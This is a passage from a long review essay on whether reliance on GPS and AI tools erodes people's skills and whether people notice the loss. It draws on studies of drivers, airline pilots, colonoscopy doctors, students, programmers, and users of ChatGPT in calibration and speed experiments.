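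GPS may also keep some people driving who would otherwise stop and get no practice at all, a benefit that a comparison of users and non-users would miss. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) found that among 895 drivers aged 65 and over, GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year and non-users about 5,500. However, this difference may instead exist because people who drive a lot have more use for GPS.

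An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could test how well several hundred regular GPS users navigate without it, randomly assign half of them to give up turn-by-turn directions for a year, and then test everyone again in an unfamiliar place. If lack of practice is the problem, the people who gave up GPS should improve relative to the rest. If poor navigators just use GPS more, the two groups should perform about equally well. Testing teenagers before they get their first navigation app would also help, because it would show whether future heavy users were already worse at navigating.

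### Did anyone notice?

If people had lost skill without noticing, heavy GPS users would do worse on tests but rate their sense of direction as highly as everyone else. Montreal drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use fit that pattern, but drivers who felt they needed GPS rated their sense of direction much lower.

| Study | Measure of GPS use | Link with tested navigation | Link with self-rated sense of direction |
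| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, 50 drivers | Lifetime hours | Worse on 5 of 11 measures | None (0.07) |
| Same drivers | Feeling dependent | Worse on 2 of 11 measures | Much lower (−0.58) |
| Topete and colleagues, 249 people, 61 tested | Feeling dependent | Worse (−0.34) | Much lower (−0.56) |
| Same people | Turn-by-turn use | No clear link (−0.23) | Lower (−0.46) |
| Morrissey and colleagues, 895 older drivers | How often they use it | None | Lower |

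The zero correlation for lifetime hours of GPS use is unusual. Miola and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of self-rated sense of direction. Nine found that heavier GPS users rated themselves lower, and the pooled correlation was −0.25. This suggests that people who rely heavily on GPS are at least partly aware that they navigate poorly without it.

This doesn't show that they noticed themselves getting worse. Part of the link probably comes from the questionnaires. The one used in Montreal measured GPS dependence partly by asking how easily people get lost without it, which is close to asking about their sense of direction. People may also have thought of themselves as bad navigators since childhood. The older drivers who used GPS most frequently rated themselves lower but did no worse on the tests, so some may have been underrating themselves.

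To find out whether people notice a loss of skill, researchers have to follow the same people over time and see whether their self-ratings fall with their skill. Only the Montreal follow-up did anything like this. The correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating was 0.29, but its interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, nearly the full range of possible correlations. With 13 people, this result is no evidence either way, though Dahmani and Bohbot read it as a sign that skill fell while self-ratings held steady.

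Research on aging shows that such a mismatch is possible. *Age-Related Differences and Cognitive Correlates of Self-Reported and Direct Navigation Performance* describes work by Taillade and colleagues in which older adults were worse than younger ones at finding their way but rated themselves no lower. The older adults may not have known they were worse, or they may have been thinking of everyday trips that still went well. Self-ratings are also imprecise. *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance* reports that they tend to follow ability, although some groups overrate or underrate themselves. But among 78 students in *The relationship between object-based spatial ability and virtual navigation performance*, those who navigated well in Sea Hero Quest did not necessarily rate their sense of direction highly.

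These studies concern beliefs about skill, and none measured the awareness gap. That would require asking drivers how much of a route they had chosen themselves and comparing their answers with what they did. Topete and colleagues came closest when they found that people said they use GPS less in places they know well. That would be sensible offloading, but the researchers relied on self-reports and did not track participants' phones. Among the older drivers who used GPS, about 12% said they sometimes keep it on for an entire familiar journey. Some may only want the traffic news, and others may no longer know the way.

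### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

The GPS finding most likely to apply to AI is that people can complete a task with help and learn little from it. A student who gets a clear explanation from a chatbot may learn as little as the tourist who followed GPS to the hotel. The kind of help people get from AI will probably matter more than how long they use it, because a person who asks AI to check a date hands over much less of the thinking than one who asks it what to conclude. GPS is a weak precedent for lost skill, though, and studies of pilots and doctors are closer to the work that AI now does.

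The comparison is less useful for awareness, because navigation gives people unusually good feedback. A driver who takes a wrong turn soon sees an unfamiliar street, and one whose phone dies finds out how well they know the way. Drivers can also see the route on the screen and know that they didn't plan it. AI text has no such visible marker, and in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words often claimed the idea as their own a week later. If people only partly notice what they offload to GPS, they may well notice less of what they offload to AI.

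Even in navigation, people miss some mistakes. A driver whose app picks a route that is ten minutes slower will still arrive and will probably never find out. Dahmani and Bohbot mention a more serious case from northern Canada, where the direct route GPS gives is rarely the best one because it doesn't account for whether the ground is safe. Inuit travelers who know how to read the wind and snowdrifts can spot the problem before setting out.

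A weak argument is harder to notice than a wrong turn. It is more like a slow route, which still gets the driver to the destination. Suppose a manager asks AI whether to close a branch office and gets a well-written memo in favor that ignores the cost of losing its staff. The manager and the directors find it convincing. If profits fall a year later, they could blame the economy, and nobody would have a reason to reread the memo.

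## What does taking the AI away reveal?

Researchers can find out whether people can still do a task alone by taking the AI away and testing them. Suppose a hospital plans to give its radiologists an AI that marks possible tumors. In a full withdrawal test, researchers would measure the radiologists' accuracy before they get the AI, while they use it, and after the hospital removes it. They would also test radiologists at a similar hospital that never had the AI. If accuracy without AI fell at the first hospital but held steady at the second, using the AI probably caused the decline.

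Few studies include all of this, and each omission allows a different mistake.

| Missing part | Possible mistake |
| --- | --- |
| Test before the AI arrives | Thinking that people got worse when they were never very good |
| Test with the AI | Thinking that people used the AI and kept their skill when they mostly ignored it |
| Test after removal | Taking the AI's accuracy for the person's |
| Group that never had AI | Blaming the AI for a change in the patients, the season or the person's experience |

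Good results at work are weak evidence of unaided skill because, as Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, doctors can reach the same decision with an AI after doing very different amounts of thinking. A low score without AI is also ambiguous. The person may have lost the skill (deskilling), never acquired it (never-skilling), or absorbed the AI's errors (mis-skilling), three problems that Greengrass distinguishes.

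### Pilots without their flight computers

Macnamara and colleagues drew their evidence on pilots from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). In that study, 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off, but the pilots stayed on course almost all the time without either. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases by hand and 2% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble holding their speed after an aborted landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in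 one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots were much worse at the thinking that a flight computer normally does for them. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practiced it. Nearly all of them tuned in the beacon and reached it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one finished without a significant error.

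The researchers also secretly made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Five didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose navigation skills when they stop following what the computer is doing, and could keep them by following along. The correlation might also arise because easily distracted people are worse navigators, with or without years of automation.

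Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to highly automated planes, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had stayed on older ones. So it shows that the pilots navigated badly without the computer, but leaves open whether they had once been better. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that makes a decline more plausible. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to a known standard and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental work such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the plane's position. Most of what people hand to AI is closer to this mental work than to handling the controls.

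### Does AI make doctors miss more in colonoscopies?

AI for colonoscopy analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' performance without AI had declined after they started using it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. It compares only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would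 have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study's main result is a non-randomized comparison of patients seen before and after the AI arrived. All the doctors were exposed to AI, so exposure was not randomized among them either. Budzyń and colleagues call the study observational in their title, and the review calls it a non-randomized before-and-after comparison. Cash, Kelly and colleagues write in *Is AI making us stupid?* that once the AI had arrived, doctors had access to it at random for some cases and not others. This is compatible with the other descriptions, because random access would decide only which of the later patients got AI.

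The drop could therefore have other causes, such as the seasonal variation, different mix of patients and trends over time that the review mentions. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for factors they had measured (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change), but adjustment can't account for factors they didn't record. Comparison with a few similar centers that hadn't yet adopted AI would have helped a lot, because a seasonal dip should have appeared there too. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI might explain it.

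A Norwegian trial has since followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

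| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, they found polyps almost exactly as often as before they had used it (odds ratio 1.03, adjusted for differences between patients). However, their first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, and doctors who had done only a few hundred colonoscopies would normally improve in that time. A loss of skill could have canceled out that improvement, but we can't tell without a group of trainees who never used AI. Some of these doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

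The experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either, but they had done no better with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have disliked the tool and used it little, and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes still does all the searching, so there is no reason to expect them to get worse at it. The Norwegian result is therefore less reassuring about doctors who depend on AI than about doctors who use it as these ones did.

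The timing of the tests may also explain why the studies disagree. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided colonoscopies while the same doctors were using AI on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured them after the AI was gone, and suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box to appear might search less thoroughly even when the AI is off. If so, the Polish doctors could still have found the adenomas they missed if they had searched as they did before. To check, researchers could ask some doctors to search as carefully as they can on their next unaided cases. If the problem is habit, their detection rate should recover at once, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain.

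Other research on colonoscopy is mostly encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues discuss work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up for three years after a hospital introduced AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, though doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than conventionally trained ones. The study compared only six doctors, so the AI-trained ones may just have been more talented.

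### People who are still learning

Several teams have run randomized experiments on learners, who are easier to study this way than surgeons or pilots. These experiments test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, rather than whether it makes them lose one they already have.

In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students practiced a new math topic with one of two AI tools or with none. The first tool would solve the practice problems for them. According to Cash and colleagues, students with this tool did better in practice than students with no AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI. The second tool was a tutor that probed what students knew and filled in gaps without giving them the answers. Its users did no worse on the test than students who had practiced without AI. Both groups had AI, so the difference between them came from how much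 of the work it did. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the first tool was helping students learn.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half of them had access to a chatbot that could write the entire solution. Then they all took a 27-point quiz without AI. The chatbot group had not completed the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, gives the average scores as 50% for the chatbot group and 67% for the other group.

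Shen and Tamkin attribute part of the gap to mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, compared with one for the typical AI user. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Those who had the chatbot write or repair their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. The two highest scorers first had it write the code, just as the delegators did, and then asked questions until they understood the result. (These groups had between two and seven members and the programmers chose their own approach, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

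Withdrawal tests can also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so after explicit warnings, and Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. Any online study that relies only on telling people not to use AI may have the same problem, and cheating could distort the results in either direction, depending on which group does more of it.

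Agents that edit code directly take over even more of the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, even though they started from better code.

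Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but novices did as well as experts with the agent, even though the novices understood less of what they handed in. An employer could not have told from the finished games which of these students could fix them.

### Lost skill or less effort?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse at fractions after about 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. That seems too short for an adult to forget how to add fractions. In the first experiment, participants solved 12 problems either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

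Part of this difference came from a flaw in the design. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this check without knowing any arithmetic. The AI group lost six members and the other group lost 43, many of whom were probably its weakest.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI and used those scores to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples, which they removed at the same time as the chatbot. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with AI users getting 71% right and the others 77%. AI users skipped 10% of questions and the others 7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.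 The effects were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. AI users got 76% right and skipped 8% of questions, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%.

Liu and colleagues counted a skipped question as wrong. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in correct answers. Some people would have gotten the skipped questions wrong anyway, but a good part of what looks like lower ability may be lower willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more of a chore. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to persist than an accountant whose AI goes down the day before a tax deadline.

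As in the programming study, how people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final fraction problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the comparison group, which had no AI. But members of the AI group who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, since the AI can't have helped them if they never used it. Some of the difference between answer-seekers and hint-seekers may also have been there from the start.

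The researchers tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next morning, or whether it would grow with months of use.

### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues argue that learned skills are at greater risk than basic mental abilities. Skills such as arithmetic or flying a plane come from practice and fade without it. All of these skills draw on basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention.

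Their main argument is that basic abilities are hard to change. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks, but the improvement rarely spreads to others. If months of training barely strengthen working memory, letting an AI write one's emails probably won't weaken it much. On this view, a lawyer who hands all contract drafting to AI may get worse at drafting contracts but will be no more forgetful or distractible than before.

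This expectation is reasonable but indirect. An ability that is hard to improve can still be damaged. Training adds little to an adult's eyesight, for example, but poor light and neglect can make it worse. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have effects of a similar size. None of the experiments above lasted long enough to test this, and most measured only performance on the task people had just done with AI.

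The argument is also only partly reassuring. Fifteen of the 16 Boeing pilots made significant errors when they had to navigate without the computer, even though they presumably had normal working memories.

### Did people know what had happened to their skill?

A test without AI shows whether people still have a skill, but not whether they normally use it. It also can't show what they believe about their skill, so researchers have to ask them that too.

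Many of these studies didn't measure how people judged their own performance. Casner and colleagues asked pilots how often they practiced, and Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot. The colonoscopy studies compared records of procedures, which can't show what the doctors thought.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it. In written comments, some said that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered after taking the quiz, which may have revealed the gaps to them. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the agent also reported understanding their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. These students were closer to offloading knowingly than to offloading without noticing.

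People who learn less with AI often seem to have some idea that they did. We don't know how accurate that idea is, because someone who says they learned "a bit less" may have learned half as much. Asking people to predict their scores just before an unaided test, as Ward did with Google users, would allow a direct comparison between their predicted and actual scores.

People may be less aware of how hard they are working when they use AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 software developers studied code with and without AI while reacting to small vibrations, a standard way to measure mental load. They reacted 11.2% more slowly with AI, which suggests that it increased their mental load, and the extra load continued when they were tested without it. Yet they rated the work about equally difficult in both conditions. Their test scores were too close to perfect to show whether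 AI had affected their understanding.

Even a complete withdrawal test can miss offloading if people know the AI is off. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will catch a tumor they miss will probably search the scan carefully. They may get an excellent score, then go back the next day to glancing at whatever the AI has marked.

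## Can users tell how much they rely on AI?

Asking radiologists is the simplest way to find out how they work on an ordinary day with the AI on. Researchers have put similar questions to office workers and students, and those who trust AI more tend to report thinking less. But people can report only the offloading they have noticed. Other researchers have compared people's estimates of their scores and working times with AI to the real figures. The estimates are often wrong, but that doesn't mean people also misjudge how much of the thinking they left to the AI.

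### What surveys can find

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in various professions who use generative AI at work. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one and whether the AI had made that thinking easier or harder. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Using AI also shifted participants' effort from gathering information to checking the AI's output and fitting it to the job.

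Surveys can pick up thinking that leaves no trace in the finished work. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who considers an AI's text critically and decides to leave it unedited.

They also accept that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked about actions that would show it. They first gave participants examples, such as checking the tone of a generated email. The examples may have helped people recall thinking they would otherwise have forgotten to mention, and may also have led them to report checks they usually make but had skipped that time.

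Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on measures of critical thinking, and that offloading statistically accounted for the link. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people using both self-ratings and performance tests, and also interviewed 50 people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the analysis was correlational and that the link was strongest among the youngest users. Performance tests improve on self-ratings alone, but like tests without AI, they show what people can do rather than what they normally do.

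Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026). Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection (a standardized coefficient of −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less drive to understand why things work (−0.21). A coefficient of −0.66 means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would report about two thirds of a standard deviation less reflection. The pattern was similar for newer and more experienced AI users.

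All of these measures came from one questionnaire that students filled in once, so students who never much liked reflecting may just use AI more. Choudhuri and colleagues say that they report associations and not causes, though they go on to propose a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens the habits that would keep it in check. (The paper also has some slips in its statistics. The interval for the coefficient of −0.21 runs from 0.09 to 0.34, so at least one sign is wrong.)

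Reflection is especially hard to measure through self-reports because it includes noticing gaps in one's own understanding, and a student who is bad at this may not know it.

### Why surveys miss the people who don't notice

Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees send AI drafts without really reading them. If 25 of them know this and admit it, a survey will count only those 25. The other 15 will sincerely say they read every draft, and their answers will look just like those of colleagues who do. If none of the 40 had noticed their offloading, the survey would show no offloading at all.

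A survey therefore measures only how much employees believe they rely on AI. To find the awareness gap, the company would also need to observe how much they actually rely on it, for instance by checking whether they catch a wrong figure in a draft. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) raises the possibility that workers don't notice their own offloading. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that research on offloading to AI assistants is still mostly theoretical or correlational.

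The same problem makes it hard to interpret changes in survey results over time. If fewer employees say they skip checks this year than last, they may be checking more, or they may have stopped noticing when they don't.

### Two ways to be badly calibrated

Researchers can learn more by asking people to estimate something that has a right answer, such as their test score. Confidence calibration is the match between how well people think they did and how well they actually did. It involves two abilities, and a person can have either one without the other.

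In a hypothetical test, Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. Ana is 95% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one. Her confidence implies a score of about nine, so she overestimates her score by about three. But because she is less sure of her wrong answers, she knows which ones to check again. Ben is 60% sure of every answer, which correctly implies a score of six, but he can't tell which four are wrong.

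Ana overestimates her accuracy overall, while Ben can't tell his right answers from his wrong ones. Researchers often measure the ability to tell them apart with the AUC, which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana would score 1 and Ben 0.5, the same as guessing.

Ben's problem is often worse for someone working with AI. A lawyer who overrates contracts by a constant amount can learn to lower their ratings. But if the lawyer feels equally sure of every clause, they won't know which ones to reread, and they will skim the AI's mistakes along with everything else.

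### Law school questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Participants had ChatGPT open beside the questions and had to send it at least one message about each. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for the 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. They thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate that the researchers round to about four points.

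The second experiment in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* is a reason for caution about the title's implication that AI made people overconfident. The researchers used their own comparison group and promised everyone extra money for estimating their scores accurately.

| Second experiment | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
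| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and raised estimates by 3.5, so people's estimates followed the improvement almost exactly. Both groups were also about equally bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. (The researchers dropped 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.)

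In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues found roughly twice as much bias with AI as in the earlier study without it. The second experiment is a better test of whether AI causes the extra bias, because both groups worked under the same conditions with the same promise of extra pay. It shows that people judge their own reasoning on these questions poorly with or without AI. With AI, they perform better but are somewhat more confident in their wrong answers.

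Much of the overestimation with AI may come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants in the first experiment guessed afterwards that it would get nearly 18 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. At least one guess must have been above 20, which slightly inflates the average guess. Someone who copies every answer from a chatbot they think is nearly perfect will expect a high score, whatever they think they contributed.

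#### Does knowing about AI help?

Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and those who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

That conclusion is too strong for a link that accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The participants also rated their own AI literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test scores too. The links were even weaker for the part of the questionnaire on judging AI critically (0.10 and 0.14). Feeling knowledgeable about AI evidently doesn't protect people from overestimating themselves. Finding out whether actual knowledge does would require a test of AI knowledge.

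### Help with memory and help with judgment

Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate*, had people make diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of support for memory and for judgment. In a hospital, for example, memory support might keep a patient's symptoms on the screen, while judgment support might suggest a diagnosis. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked unaided. Those with judgment support were overconfident, and those with both kinds of support were underconfident.

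This result counts against the idea that people take credit for whatever the AI contributes. If they did, getting more help should not have made them less confident. Perhaps people who hand over nearly everything notice how little they did and hesitate to trust an answer that doesn't feel like theirs. A doctor who still has to remember the symptoms may feel involved enough to trust the diagnosis, even if the AI suggested it. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking people how much of each decision was their own.

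If this is right, ambient AI may be more likely to cause overconfidence than a tool that takes over a whole task, because ambient AI usually helps with one step and leaves the person busy with the others. The results also suggest that overconfidence is not a reliable sign of offloading. A hospital that looked for overconfident doctors could miss those who had handed the most work to AI.

Cheatle and Banks found that support made calibration worse, but people in the second law school experiment were equally overconfident with and without AI. The tasks may explain the difference, because people without AI were already badly wrong about their scores on the law school questions, which left less room for AI to worsen calibration.

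### Time and effort

People also expect AI to save more time than it does. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 401 Americans predicted how long it would take to do 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarizing a long article. Another 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot. The researchers counted only correct, reasonable answers.

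People's predictions of how long tasks would take were off by less than three seconds on average when they worked alone, but almost a minute too short when they worked with AI. They expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved no significant time overall, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On one logic puzzle, people expected the AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer. The chatbot's explanations were long and hard to follow, and one participant asked it to use simpler terms.

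The average prediction for working alone looks more accurate than the predictions for each type of task, because errors in opposite directions roughly canceled out. People underestimated the time by 29 seconds on tasks that involved processing and combining information, and overestimated it by 24 seconds on tasks that involved creating or editing content. With AI, they underestimated it in every category.

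Participants reported 0.61 points less effort on a seven-point scale when they used the AI, even though the work took about the same time. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. A chatbot that answers in three seconds seems fast, and it is easy to forget the time spent writing the request and reading the answer. Participants who pasted in the instructions reported less effort than those who wrote their own prompts, but they didn't finish significantly faster.

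Most of the people who made the predictions did not do the tasks. Yu and colleagues designed the study this way because anyone who had already seen a task would do it differently. They therefore found a mismatch between what people expect of AI and how long other people take with it. This doesn't show that anyone misjudged work they had just done, and someone who had tried a few of the tasks with the chatbot might have predicted much better.

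The drop in effort could help people notice their offloading. If a summary that usually takes effort to write suddenly takes none, that is a clue that something else did the work. People may ignore the clue or take it as a sign of their own skill, as research on fluency suggests. But participants reported the drop in effort, so they had at least noticed it.

### METR's developer trial

In an early 2025 trial, software developers misjudged how AI affected their own speed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them 20% faster.

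The slowdown did not recur in METR's (2026) follow-up, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks both figures understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

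It is harder to say whether developers still misjudge their speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR did not time the respondents, and when it published the survey in May 2026, the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had both timed developers and asked them how much AI sped them up. AI tools are much better than they were in early 2025, so developers who believe that AI speeds them up could now be right.

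The cause of the mistake probably remains, though. A developer does each task only once, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. They have to imagine working without AI, which gets harder the longer it has been since they last did. Similarly, the user who accepted Gmail's suggested reply about the cake never sees what they would have written on their own.

### A wrong score doesn't show who did the thinking

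Someone who copies 20 answers from ChatGPT and thinks 17 are right, when only 13 are, may still know that ChatGPT did the reasoning. When Fernandes and colleagues asked the 246 participants in their first experiment how they had used the chatbot, 145 described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. On average, these participants overestimated their scores by almost four points, but they knew they had relied on the chatbot and said so openly.

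Conversely, a participant might correctly guess that they got 13 right and believe they had reasoned their way to all of them, even though they would have accepted almost anything ChatGPT suggested. Their estimate would still get full marks on a test of confidence calibration.

One question in the first experiment comes closer to measuring who did the thinking. On average, participants estimated that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI and thought they had solved 16.5 with it, so they credited ChatGPT with about five extra points. Judging by the earlier study of people without AI, the real benefit was closer to 3.5 points. If anything, participants overestimated how much the AI helped. But their estimates of what they could have done alone are only weak evidence of how much of the work they did themselves when using AI.

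Poor self-monitoring makes unnoticed offloading more plausible. People who feel almost as sure of wrong answers as of right ones get little warning when they accept a mistake, so they have less reason to question whether they were thinking at all. But poor self-monitoring does not show that they believed they were thinking.

An experiment could measure how well people recognize their reliance on a chatbot by randomly varying its answers. Suppose people said they had worked out 12 of 20 answers themselves, but changing the chatbot's answer changed theirs on 18 of the questions. They would be claiming 60% of the work when their own judgment had decided about 10% of the answers, an awareness gap of 50 percentage points. They could have this gap even if they had all guessed their scores correctly.

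## Does well-calibrated trust mean that judgment is being used?

Someone can know exactly how often an AI is right and still not think about any of its answers. An accurate view of a system's reliability therefore doesn't show that a person is using judgment, although researchers have long treated it as a safeguard against relying on the system too much.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust calibration is how well that trust matches what the system can do. People who overtrust a system may fail to step in when something goes wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads people to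 reject useful help, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

People don't always rely on what they trust. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to turn it on, or find that turning it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, even though it was "terrible at math", because it was the only help available at 2 a.m.

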